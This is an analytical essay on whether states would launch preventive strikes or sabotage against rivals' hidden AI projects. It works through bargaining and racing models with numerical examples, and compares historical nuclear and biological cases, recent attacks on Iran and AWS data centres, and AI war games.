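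How long the state can safely wait depends on how close the project is to completion. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the fact that a state is arming. With AI, even the developers may not know how long completion will take. A state that thinks it has only two weeks may feel unable to check its sources, which it could do if it thought it had two years.

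### Why rational states might fight

The observing state can also negotiate, but the strike rule assumes it can only attack or do nothing. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fight when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing on the likely result beforehand. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger has an 80% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting whether or not it won. The stronger state can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from war and the weaker one 20 − 10 = 10. Any division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both than war.

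Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor and assumes that states can usually divide or trade whatever is in dispute. He then finds two convincing explanations for war. The first is that states have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, so they cannot settle their disagreement just by talking. The second is that they can see a deal both would prefer to war but cannot trust each other to keep it. He puts preventive war under the second explanation, because a rising power could promise to be generous later but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong enough.

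Both explanations apply to a race for superintelligence. A developer knows more about its progress than its rivals do, and may gain by understating it. It might offer to share the benefits of a finished system, but nobody could enforce the offer against a country that had become overwhelmingly powerful. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers this commitment problem the greater danger. If that is right, better monitoring would not be enough to prevent a war, because a state with perfect information about its rival's progress could attack because of that progress.

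The bargaining model fits AI badly in some respects. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it makes little sense to treat a race with such large and sudden rewards as a negotiation over how to divide them. A superintelligence that escaped its developer's control would also harm the winner of the race as well as the loser. And Fearon's private information is something one side knows and could in principle reveal, but a laboratory might not know whether its next model will be able to take over AI research.

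### Attacks on states that are building nothing

Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. In their model, one state decides whether to invest, and its adversary decides whether to attack before the investment pays off. If the adversary can see the decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and there is peace. If investments can go undetected, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The adversary knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

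A simplified version of the game shows how often such attacks would be mistaken. Assume that a strike makes a secret project a bad investment, and that the observer has searched and found nothing. If the observer never attacked after a fruitless search, its rival could safely build in secret. If the rival never built in secret, those attacks would be pointless. The two therefore settle on a mixture, in which the rival occasionally builds and the observer occasionally attacks without evidence. The observer will be willing to mix only if attacking and waiting look equally good, which means that p after silence must equal C / (sL). The share of these attacks that hit a state with no project is therefore

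1 − C / (sL).

That is 80% with a threshold of 20%, and 98% with a threshold of 2%. A more effective strike lowers the threshold, so a larger share of strikes would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro find the same perverse result in their model, where more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming.

Of the established models, this one is closest to the problem of hidden AI projects. It supports MAIM's defenders on one point, because rivals in the model can deter a visible project by threatening to attack it. But peace depends on the threat of preventive war deterring the investment. As the earlier condition for deterrence showed, a developer with much to gain and little to lose may go ahead even when it expects its rivals to notice. Debs and Monteiro also separate military investment from ordinary economic growth, which is difficult with AI. A company may build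 the same data centre and train the same model for a commercial product, so a government that held back to avoid an attack would give up economic growth as well as a weapon.

### Keeping a rival guessing

Uncertainty makes attack more likely in *Known Unknowns*, but it can also protect a weak state. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power, A, facing a small power, B, that may have acquired advanced weapons. B decides whether to invest in weapons, though the investment may fail, and then whether to allow inspections that are cheap and never wrong. A then decides whether to attack. Some versions of A never want to attack and some always do, while an opportunist attacks only if B seems weak enough. There is also a small chance that B is "crazy", meaning it might share its weapons with terrorists.

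For the opportunist, suppose an attack would bring a gain of 3 if B were unarmed. If B were armed, its weapons would cost A an extra 8, after allowing for the benefit of removing them from a possibly crazy owner. With x as the probability that B is armed, A attacks only if

3 − 8x > 0, which means x < 3/8.

B is therefore safe, even if unarmed, once A thinks the chance that B is armed is above 37.5%. Baliga and Sjöström call ambiguity a substitute for weapons. If B had to reveal whether it was armed, it would have a stronger reason to acquire weapons, because A cannot credibly promise to leave an unarmed B alone. Ambiguity can thus reduce the spread of weapons, but it also leads to some mistakes, such as an opportunist attacking B when B is armed.

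An AI project mostly has the opposite effect, since a higher p in the strike rule makes an attack more attractive, whereas a higher x in this model deters it. This is because B's weapons are finished and can be used in its defence, while an unfinished AI project offers no protection and gives rivals a reason to act. The model might fit better at the end of a race, when a state could benefit from letting others wonder whether it already had a superintelligence. The model also relies on perfect inspections, and no comparable inspection exists for a laboratory that might be months from a breakthrough.

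Still, Baliga and Sjöström's result is a useful caution about demands for transparency. A state might refuse inspectors because it is hiding a dangerous project, or because it is further behind than its rivals think and would rather they not find out. Refusal alone is therefore weak evidence of a secret project.

### Fear of the other side's first strike

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar left, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling applied this reciprocal fear of surprise attack to nuclear forces. His argument assumes that each side likes peace best but would much rather attack than be attacked. Under those conditions, two states that want nothing from each other could still end up fighting.

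Suppose a state loses nothing if there is peace, 20 if it strikes first, and 100 if its rival strikes first. It should strike first if it thinks the chance of an imminent attack is above 20%. Its rival can make the same calculation, so anything that makes one government more afraid of an attack gives the other more reason to fear one too.

Arnold describes a similar "preemptive spiral" between two AI powers. Each expects that seeming close to superintelligence will prompt the other to attack, so each wants to attack first. The spiral is plausible, but the incentive is weaker than in Schelling's case. A nuclear first strike may destroy the weapons that threaten the attacker, whereas a rival whose data centres are bombed can still use its missiles and hackers against the attacker's data centres. If striking first only halved the chance of being attacked, r would have to exceed 40% in the example.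 If it made no difference to that chance, the fear of being attacked would give no reason to strike.

A state that expects to lose its own project might instead want to make sure its rival loses one too. That would preserve the balance between them, but it does not require striking first. States would have less reason to strike early if they could reliably sabotage each other's projects after an attack, provided those projects were still visible enough to hit.

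### When knowing more makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a different kind of model, which complicates the argument so far, since that argument suggests that states should want to know as much about each other as possible. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is one minus the team's safety level.

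A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. With maximum enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ / e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader with a small lead therefore takes few precautions. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams.

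| Enmity (e) and range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The percentages are the chance of disaster. Complete ignorance is never worse than the other two cases, which is why Armstrong and colleagues call too much information a curse. But states deciding how much to spy on each other already know something about their own capabilities, so the relevant comparison for them is between the last two columns. Learning about a rival raises the risk in the first row, has no effect in the second and lowers the risk in the third.

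Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by letting luck play a part. In their model, a state with a lead of d in performance wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and more than 99% if m is 10. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut corners on safety. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually less risky than private information.

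A race towards an intelligence recursion might be one of the exceptions. Even a small lead could decide its outcome, so two closely matched rivals that monitor each other accurately might both neglect safety. The monitoring that prevents mistaken strikes would then make an accident more likely. It is unclear how much weight this deserves, because neither model includes sabotage between the states. A state that found itself narrowly behind might attack the leader instead of taking more risks, and a leader that expected this might slow down.

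### How much leaders think they stand to lose

The threshold for a strike depends heavily on L, which nobody has observed. Fearon returns to the question of war in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people can, will probably not let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces or block a nuclear attack. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect important systems from networks, and the attacker could never test its plan in realistic conditions. Delaney similarly expects that even if a state used swarms of tiny drones to try to disable an entire arsenal, potentially dozens of warheads would remain usable.

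If Fearon is right, a nuclear power has much less to fear from a rival's AI than MAIM's proponents suggest. Lowering L from 1,000 to 100 raises the threshold in the example from 2% to 20%, so the poorly informed state no longer attacks after silence. But the governments involved would have to believe him. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, whatever its real abilities. Miles Brundage, also in the collection, warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

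Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises RAND research by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as finding that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He notes that informing policymakers might therefore increase the danger, although keeping them uninformed sounds crazy. Ignorance would also be risky, since leaders who first took AI seriously during a crisis would have very little time to think.

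RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about the stakes might increase the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Suppose leaders think a rival's success has a 10% chance of causing them a loss of 1,000 and a 90% chance of causing a loss of 10. Their expected loss is 109, nearly all of it from the unlikely disaster, and the threshold is about 18%.

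The worst case for a strike matters just as much. If a strike had a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that would also cost 1,000, C would rise from 10 to 30. With L at 100, the threshold would then be 60%, and the poorly informed state would ignore its alarms. Even with L at 1,000, the threshold would be 6%, just above the 5.8% probability that remains when no alarm sounds. Fear of escalation could prevent many mistaken strikes, but it would also protect real projects. It restrains missile attacks much more than covert sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would add resilience, which discourages attacks by making them less effective.

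### Does MAIM cause the danger, or does the race?

Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in their RAND critique of MAIM, warn that states with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might launch maiming attacks too early. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence would be reliable enough to justify a war, and sees no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. The worked example supports his doubt about intelligence. Even a state that knew its alarms were wrong 64% of the time could find a strike worthwhile, but it would have great difficulty defending that decision to its allies or its own public.

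Hendrycks and Khoja agree that premature attacks and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that critics blame MAIM for a danger that any race for superintelligence would create. In their view, governments that feared total domination would consider sabotage even if no one had named the practice. They see MAIM as a way to replace unstructured attacks with clearer warnings and smaller steps. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also denies advocating attacks on foreign AI facilities, and compares itself to Cold War analysis of mutual assured destruction.

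Much of this reply is right. All of the formal models can produce a mistaken attack without an announced doctrine. In *Known Unknowns*, secret arming and the fear of it are enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing itself will promote secrecy. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, also thinks the chief danger is a long period in which states are unsure of one another's progress. She concludes that a faster race could be safer, but only if governments can follow one another's progress through evidence such as published test results and the size of computing facilities. Without that transparency, a faster race would leave analysts less time to correct their mistakes.

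Announcing a readiness to strike could make an already dangerous race better or worse. It could discourage dangerous projects, which would reduce both kinds of error, but it could also drive projects into hiding. The table shows what happens if the threat halves the share of suspected projects that are dangerous, from 10% to 5%, using the same monitoring figures and 20% threshold as before.

| Situation | Mistaken strikes per 1,000 suspected projects | Dangerous projects left alone per 1,000 |
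|---|---|---|
| No threat, good monitoring | 9 | 10 |
| Threat, monitoring stays good | 10 | 5 |
| Threat, monitoring becomes poor | 95 | 25 |
| No threat, monitoring already poor | 90 | 50 |

If rivals would hide their projects anyway, as in the last row, the threat halves the number of dangerous projects left alone and adds only a few mistaken strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to have this situation in mind. But if the threat causes rivals to hide their projects, the relevant comparison is between the first row and the third. Mistaken strikes become about ten times as common, and more dangerous projects are left alone even though fewer exist.

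The comparison that applies probably differs between countries. A credible threat of sabotage could make the relatively open American laboratories much harder to monitor, but might change less in China. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that under MAIM, states should also avoid excessive hardening and accept verification. These measures could keep monitoring effective, but they need cooperation, whereas a state can issue a threat on its own. A state that announced the threat and failed to get the cooperation would risk ending up in the situation described in the third row.

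The third row also shows how successful deterrence can undermine itself. With 5% of the suspected projects dangerous, an alarm from the poor system puts p at 21%, barely above the threshold. If the share fell below about 4.8%, the state would do better to ignore its alarms, and the remaining dangerous projects would go ahead. Once developers realised this, more of them might be tempted to start a dangerous project. This is how the mixture of secret building and occasional attack in *Known Unknowns* arises.

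### Whether vagueness helps

A public promise to strike also puts pressure on the government that made it. If backing down would mean a loss of 5 in credibility, the net loss from striking falls from 10 to 5, and the threshold for striking falls from 20% to 10%. Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of ambiguity is strongest here, because a government that has been vague about its red line can ignore a doubtful alarm without appearing to break its word.

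They also point out that laws use vague terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. This comparison leaves out the courts, where someone accused of acting unreasonably can present evidence to a judge, usually after the event, and appeal the ruling. A state that suspects a hidden AI project decides alone, on secret evidence and possibly within days.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that, if other communication fails, early and limited escalation can show a rival that it has crossed a line. This is a sensible way to limit the harm from mistakes, since a government can recover from the loss of a few servers. But it works only if the rival realises it was attacked. Large training runs constantly break down on their own, so a developer might mistake a covert attack for another hardware fault and carry on. If the developer did recognise the sabotage and its project was harmless, it would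 learn only that a foreign state had been inside its systems.

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening combined with a refusal of transparency as a sign of belligerence, but hardening alone is weak evidence that a project is dangerous. Suppose 95% of dangerous projects would respond to sabotage by improving their security, and 70% of harmless ones would do the same, because no company wants intruders. Seeing better security would raise p from 10% to only about 13%. A government that took the improvement as confirmation of danger would be using a response to its own sabotage to justify that sabotage.

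Hendrycks and Khoja expect that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A project hidden well enough to defeat sabotage could therefore push such a state to attack targets it can find, such as power stations or government buildings.

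## What past hidden weapons programmes, attacks and war games show

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it. The closest evidence comes from missile, nuclear and biological programmes that governments tried to hide, and from games in which people act out an AI race. For most of the older programmes, historians now know roughly what existed and can compare it with what intelligence services believed at the time.

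### Two false alarms

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The evidence was limited. American radar had tracked Soviet test flights, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out rockets like sausages, but U-2 spy planes had photographed only a small part of the country. In February 1960 the official American estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in that year's presidential election.

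The first successful spy satellite mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. As more film came back, the US estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers fell to between 50 and 100 in June 1961 and to between 10 and 25 in September. The true number was about four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which the mistaken belief in a Soviet missile lead had helped to justify.

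Satellites could settle the question because early Soviet missiles needed large launch sites with their own railway lines, which were easy to recognise. An AI project inside an ordinary data centre has no such distinctive feature, so better satellite images would not correct a similar mistake about AI.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The nuclear case relied heavily on imported aluminium tubes, which experts at the US Department of Energy thought were for artillery rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing it.

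UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. American-led teams then searched the country and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

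Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so many officials took an empty search as a sign of good hiding. Suppose officials start out 90% sure that a programme exists. If they think inspectors would find a real one 70% of the time, a fruitless search should reduce their confidence to

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) ≈ 73%.

If they think inspectors would find it only 10% of the time, their confidence barely changes, to 89%. A government that thinks AI projects are easy to hide would be in much the same position, and an innocent rival could do little to reassure it.

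Saddam Hussein made matters worse by leaving doubt about Iraq's weapons. After his capture, he told American interrogators that he had feared revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran. His approach was close to the ambiguity that Baliga and Sjöström describe as a substitute for weapons, but it failed to deter the United States, his stronger opponent.

### A weapons programme disguised as a drug industry

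In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said it employed about 30,000 people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Soviet doctors blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found their account plausible. Washington accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention through much of the 1980s without knowing how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. Then, in October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme.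 The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and obtained visits to several sites in 1991, but Soviet officials still tried to conceal the work. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme the following year.

This is the historical case most like a hidden AI project. Fermenters and animal laboratories have ordinary medical uses, much as chips have commercial ones, so photographs of the buildings did not reveal their purpose. It took about 15 years and a senior defector to discover it. An intelligence service watching for an intelligence recursion might have only months and could not count on a defector arriving in time.

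### Osirak and Iraq's secret programme

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-built research reactor near Baghdad. The Israeli government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq's interest in equipment for separating plutonium made the suspicion reasonable, but the reactor was poorly suited to this. French engineers worked on the site and the IAEA inspected it, so Iraq would have struggled to divert much material without anyone noticing.

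In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues from Iraqi sources that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without an organised programme, and that the Osirak raid led it to start one. Within months Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar then led a secret effort to enrich uranium. By a commonly cited count, the nuclear workforce grew from about 400 to 7,000 over the following decade.

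The new programme avoided large reactors, which are hard to hide and easy to bomb. One of its main methods, electromagnetic separation, was so old-fashioned that Western analysts were not looking for it. Iraq did some of the work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex that the IAEA visited regularly.

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list contained two Iraqi nuclear sites. UN inspectors eventually found more than twenty, according to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, commissioned by the US Air Force after the war. These numbers are very close to those in the earlier hypothetical example, where a rival finds two of twenty AI sites, and in Iraq the attacker had complete control of the air and weeks to bomb.

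Defenders of the 1981 raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. An undamaged Osirak could have led to one by then. But Jafar's programme might have produced a bomb within a few more years if the 1991 war and the inspections that followed had not ended it.

### Syria's reactor in 2007

American analysts had noticed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, but could not identify it. The builders had given it false walls and a false roof, and they piped cooling water underground from the Euphrates so the site needed no cooling tower. In spring 2007 Israel shared photographs from inside the building with American officials. They showed a reactor very similar to the one North Korea had used to make plutonium.

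American intelligence officials later said they had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found neither a plant for extracting plutonium nor any work on a bomb. For that reason, President George W. Bush declined to attack. Israel had much more to fear from a Syrian bomb, and so had a lower threshold for striking. It destroyed the building on 6 September.

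The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor, but no one has proved that Syria planned to make weapons with plutonium from it. Syria cleared away the ruins, let inspectors visit once in June 2008 and then refused further visits. No evidence has emerged that it rebuilt the reactor. Israel stayed officially silent until 2018, which made it easier for Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate.

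The strike on Syria's reactor is the best precedent for the limited strike MAIM's defenders have in mind. It worked partly because Syria had only one reactor, built with foreign help that it could not easily get again. An AI developer whose data centre was destroyed could often move the work to other chips.

### Why the United States did not attack China's programme

Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China a grave danger, and in July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Khrushchev about action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, describes what followed. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power. He also argued that a strike would be politically damaging, would probably only delay China's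 programme, and might miss undiscovered facilities. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

The doubts about intelligence were justified. In late August 1964 American agencies predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but it tested one on 16 October. Debris from the explosion showed that the bomb used enriched uranium, not the plutonium analysts had expected. Bombers sent to stop a plutonium programme might not have attacked the enrichment plant.

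China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has not gone to war with the United States over them. American restraint turned out well, but it depended on officials believing they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. The example would do little to reassure a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to dominate it permanently.

### What inspectors lost in Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. But Iran has never said what became of the uranium it had already enriched. PBS gives the stock as 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. At 60%, that amount contains

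440.9 × 0.6 ≈ 265 kg

of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs require. The IAEA uses 25 kg as a rough guide to how much one bomb takes, so the stock might be enough for ten.

Inspections in Iran stopped with the attacks. In September 2025, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi called the suspension complete and "inevitable" (IAEA, 2025). He had just signed an agreement in Cairo with Iran's foreign minister on how inspections might resume, but inspectors did not get back into the bombed sites. PBS reported that by February 2026 the agency could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's stockpile.

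A longer war that began soon afterwards did not help the inspectors either. Shafaq News reported in June 2026 that three months of fighting, partly intended to keep Iran from getting a bomb, had brought no major change in the IAEA's assessment. In September the UK government (2026) complained that Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility during the latest reporting period. By November inspectors had visited one site, the undamaged Bushehr power station.

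Iran may also have an enrichment plant that escaped the bombing and that a state would have to find before it could bomb it. Iran declared a new plant at Isfahan a day before the June 2025 war, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). IAEA inspectors have never seen it. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quotes the agency as saying that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

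The strikes only partly explain this ignorance. In June 2022 Iran removed the monitoring equipment installed under its 2015 nuclear deal, and the IAEA (2025) says that the resulting gap in its knowledge of centrifuge production can never be filled. Iran could also let inspectors in now. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, citing Grossi, argue that there is no technical obstacle. Mohammed (2026), in *Grossi*, reports Iran's reply that bomb damage has blocked the routes to the underground sites. Iran is probably also keeping inspectors out because their findings would help an enemy choose its next targets.

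### Whether attacks make programmes harder to see

Outsiders understood the Iraqi and Iranian programmes less well after the attacks than before. Syria is a weaker example of this, because it had not allowed inspectors into al-Kibar before the attack and there is no sign that it started another programme afterwards.

States usually attack programmes that they already suspect of hiding something, so some of these programmes might have become more secretive anyway. Iran's had certainly done so before it was bombed. Still, the timing suggests that the attacks contributed. Iraq reorganised its nuclear work within months of the raid, and inspections in Iran stopped as soon as the bombing started. After an attack, a government learns which sites its enemies know about and has a new reason to keep the next ones secret.

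However, sabotage may be enough for a state that only wants to delay a rival's programme, even if each attack fails to end it. Iran's enrichment work became public in 2002, and since then its enemies have killed scientists, blown up equipment and bombed plants. As of November 2026, Iran had not tested a nuclear weapon.

Suppose a project needs T months of undisturbed work, and an attack every m months sets it back by d months. The project then takes roughly

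T × m / (m − d)

months. A two-year project that loses six months to an attack every year takes about four years. But if the developer hides so well that its enemies manage an attack only every second year, the same project takes 32 months. Sabotage can therefore buy a lot of time, provided that it doesn't make the next attack much harder.

Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. He expects similar attacks on AI chips to do even less, because the chips vary in design and belong to different organisations, and operators could switch off the power once they noticed. Sabotage can also provoke a rival. Within days of an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced that it would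 enrich uranium to 60%. Diplomacy also delayed Iran's programme. Under the 2015 deal, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium while inspectors watched.

Buying time might be more useful in an AI race than it was with Iran, because the leads that matter may be only months long. However, algorithms keep improving while a damaged project recovers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then after a six-month delay the project needs only

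1 / √6 ≈ 41%

of the chips it needed before. The developer could rebuild at less than half the size, and the second site would be harder to find than the first.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon Web Services data centres in the Persian Gulf region. The company said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the attacks also interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water damaged more equipment.

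AWS divides its regions into separate zones so that customers can carry on if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the three Emirati zones offline. It cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Kahn (2026) describes outages in banking and payments. Dividing the region into zones was not enough protection against an enemy that hit several sites on the same day.

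Iran was retaliating for the American operation against it. Its state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. The American military did not say whether the attacks had affected its operations.

It is hard to identify any separate response by governments to the attack on the data centres. The United States was already bombing Iran, so its conduct afterwards is weak evidence of how it would react if someone destroyed an American-owned data centre in peacetime. The strikes have had more effect on the debate about where to build data centres. Brookings asks whether the United States should put frontier AI data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as agreements announced in May 2025 would allow. It warns that air defences and reinforced buildings are expensive and might not stop sustained attacks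 by swarms of cheap drones.

For MAIM, the episode mainly confirms that a state can disable a large data centre without sophisticated weapons. It is much weaker evidence about whether governments would strike a rival's AI project. Iran attacked publicly known commercial sites, so it did not have to find a hidden project or judge how close one was to a red line. It was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether the target was worth starting a war over. It also seems to have wanted to punish the United States and its partners rather than halt the training of a particular model.

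The outages in banking and payments give some idea of how ordinary users would be harmed if a saboteur bombed several commercial data centres because it did not know which one held a secret project.

### War games about an AI race

War games let researchers watch people make decisions that no government has yet faced. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a RAND war game called Two Moonshots. In the game, players advised the American president. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have crossed the threshold of AGI and asked for government support.

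The players had to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement were true. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took options that might destabilise relations with China more seriously. They favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about the safety of the technology were more willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with China.

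This fits the earlier argument that a government that expects to lose a great deal soon has less patience for checking its evidence. But the game made detection easier than it would be in reality, because the organisers wrote the intelligence report for the players. Although the players could doubt the report, the exercise could not test whether real agencies would find such a programme.

Abecassis draws on two other exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which people play the American and Chinese sides. He says that the two countries commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. Both kept making progress, but more slowly, in what he calls a stable dynamic. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development. This suggests that covert sabotage need not lead to war, but also that it may not stop a determined rival.

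He gives no counts and acknowledges that the sample is limited. Suppose that nobody managed to halt AI development in six independent games. The true chance of success per game could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

at the usual 95% level of confidence. Real games are not independent either, because the same organisers often run several with similar rules.

The rules of these games are a bigger problem than the numbers. In a tabletop exercise, a referee or a roll of the dice usually decides how much damage an attack does, so players will find that sabotage only slows AI down if the designers already believed it. The games are better evidence about what people choose to do, but even this is doubtful when an American plays a Chinese leader, or when the player who orders a missile strike won't face the consequences.

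### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Most of the historical evidence comes from nuclear programmes, and a hidden AI project would differ from them in ways that affect how easy it is to detect. A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which have few other uses, whereas banks, hospitals and film studios can all use the chips that train a frontier model.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
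|---|---|---|
| Quantity that matters | About 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No agreed amount of compute, and the amount needed for a given capability falls every year |
| Physical test of purpose | Dust samples show whether uranium has been present and how far it was enriched | Nothing on the outside of a chip shows what it has computed |
| Making more | Each bomb needs its own fissile material | A developer can copy a finished model as a file |
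| Public proof | Instruments around the world can detect most test explosions | A developer can test a model in private |

Because of these differences, inspectors can estimate that 440.9 kg of Iranian uranium is enough for ten bombs, but nobody can tell from a count of chips how close a project is to superintelligence. The differences also make mistaken strikes more likely.

In one respect, a hidden AI project looks easier to find than Iran's missing uranium, because a watching state has more chances to notice it while it is running. The uranium needs no electricity and could sit in a tunnel for years. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents draws tens or hundreds of megawatts for as long as it runs, and its owner has to keep it supplied and repaired.

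Once the work has stopped, a secret AI project is harder to uncover than a nuclear one. By the time inspectors reached al-Kibar, nine months after the bombing, Syria had demolished the remains and put up a new building, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. An AI developer could erase the records of a secret training run, return the chips to serving ordinary customers and keep the model somewhere else.

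## Ways to make projects visible again, or to depend less on seeing them

States could agree to verification by inspectors, which could reveal activity inside a data centre that satellites and spies would miss. The inspectors would keep their own records, which a developer could not erase to hide a secret training run. States could set their red lines on things that are easier to see than AI research, such as chip factories and large clusters. They could also accept that some projects will stay hidden and try to make a rival's breakthrough easier to survive, so that governments have less reason to attack on poor evidence.

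### What inspectors would have to check

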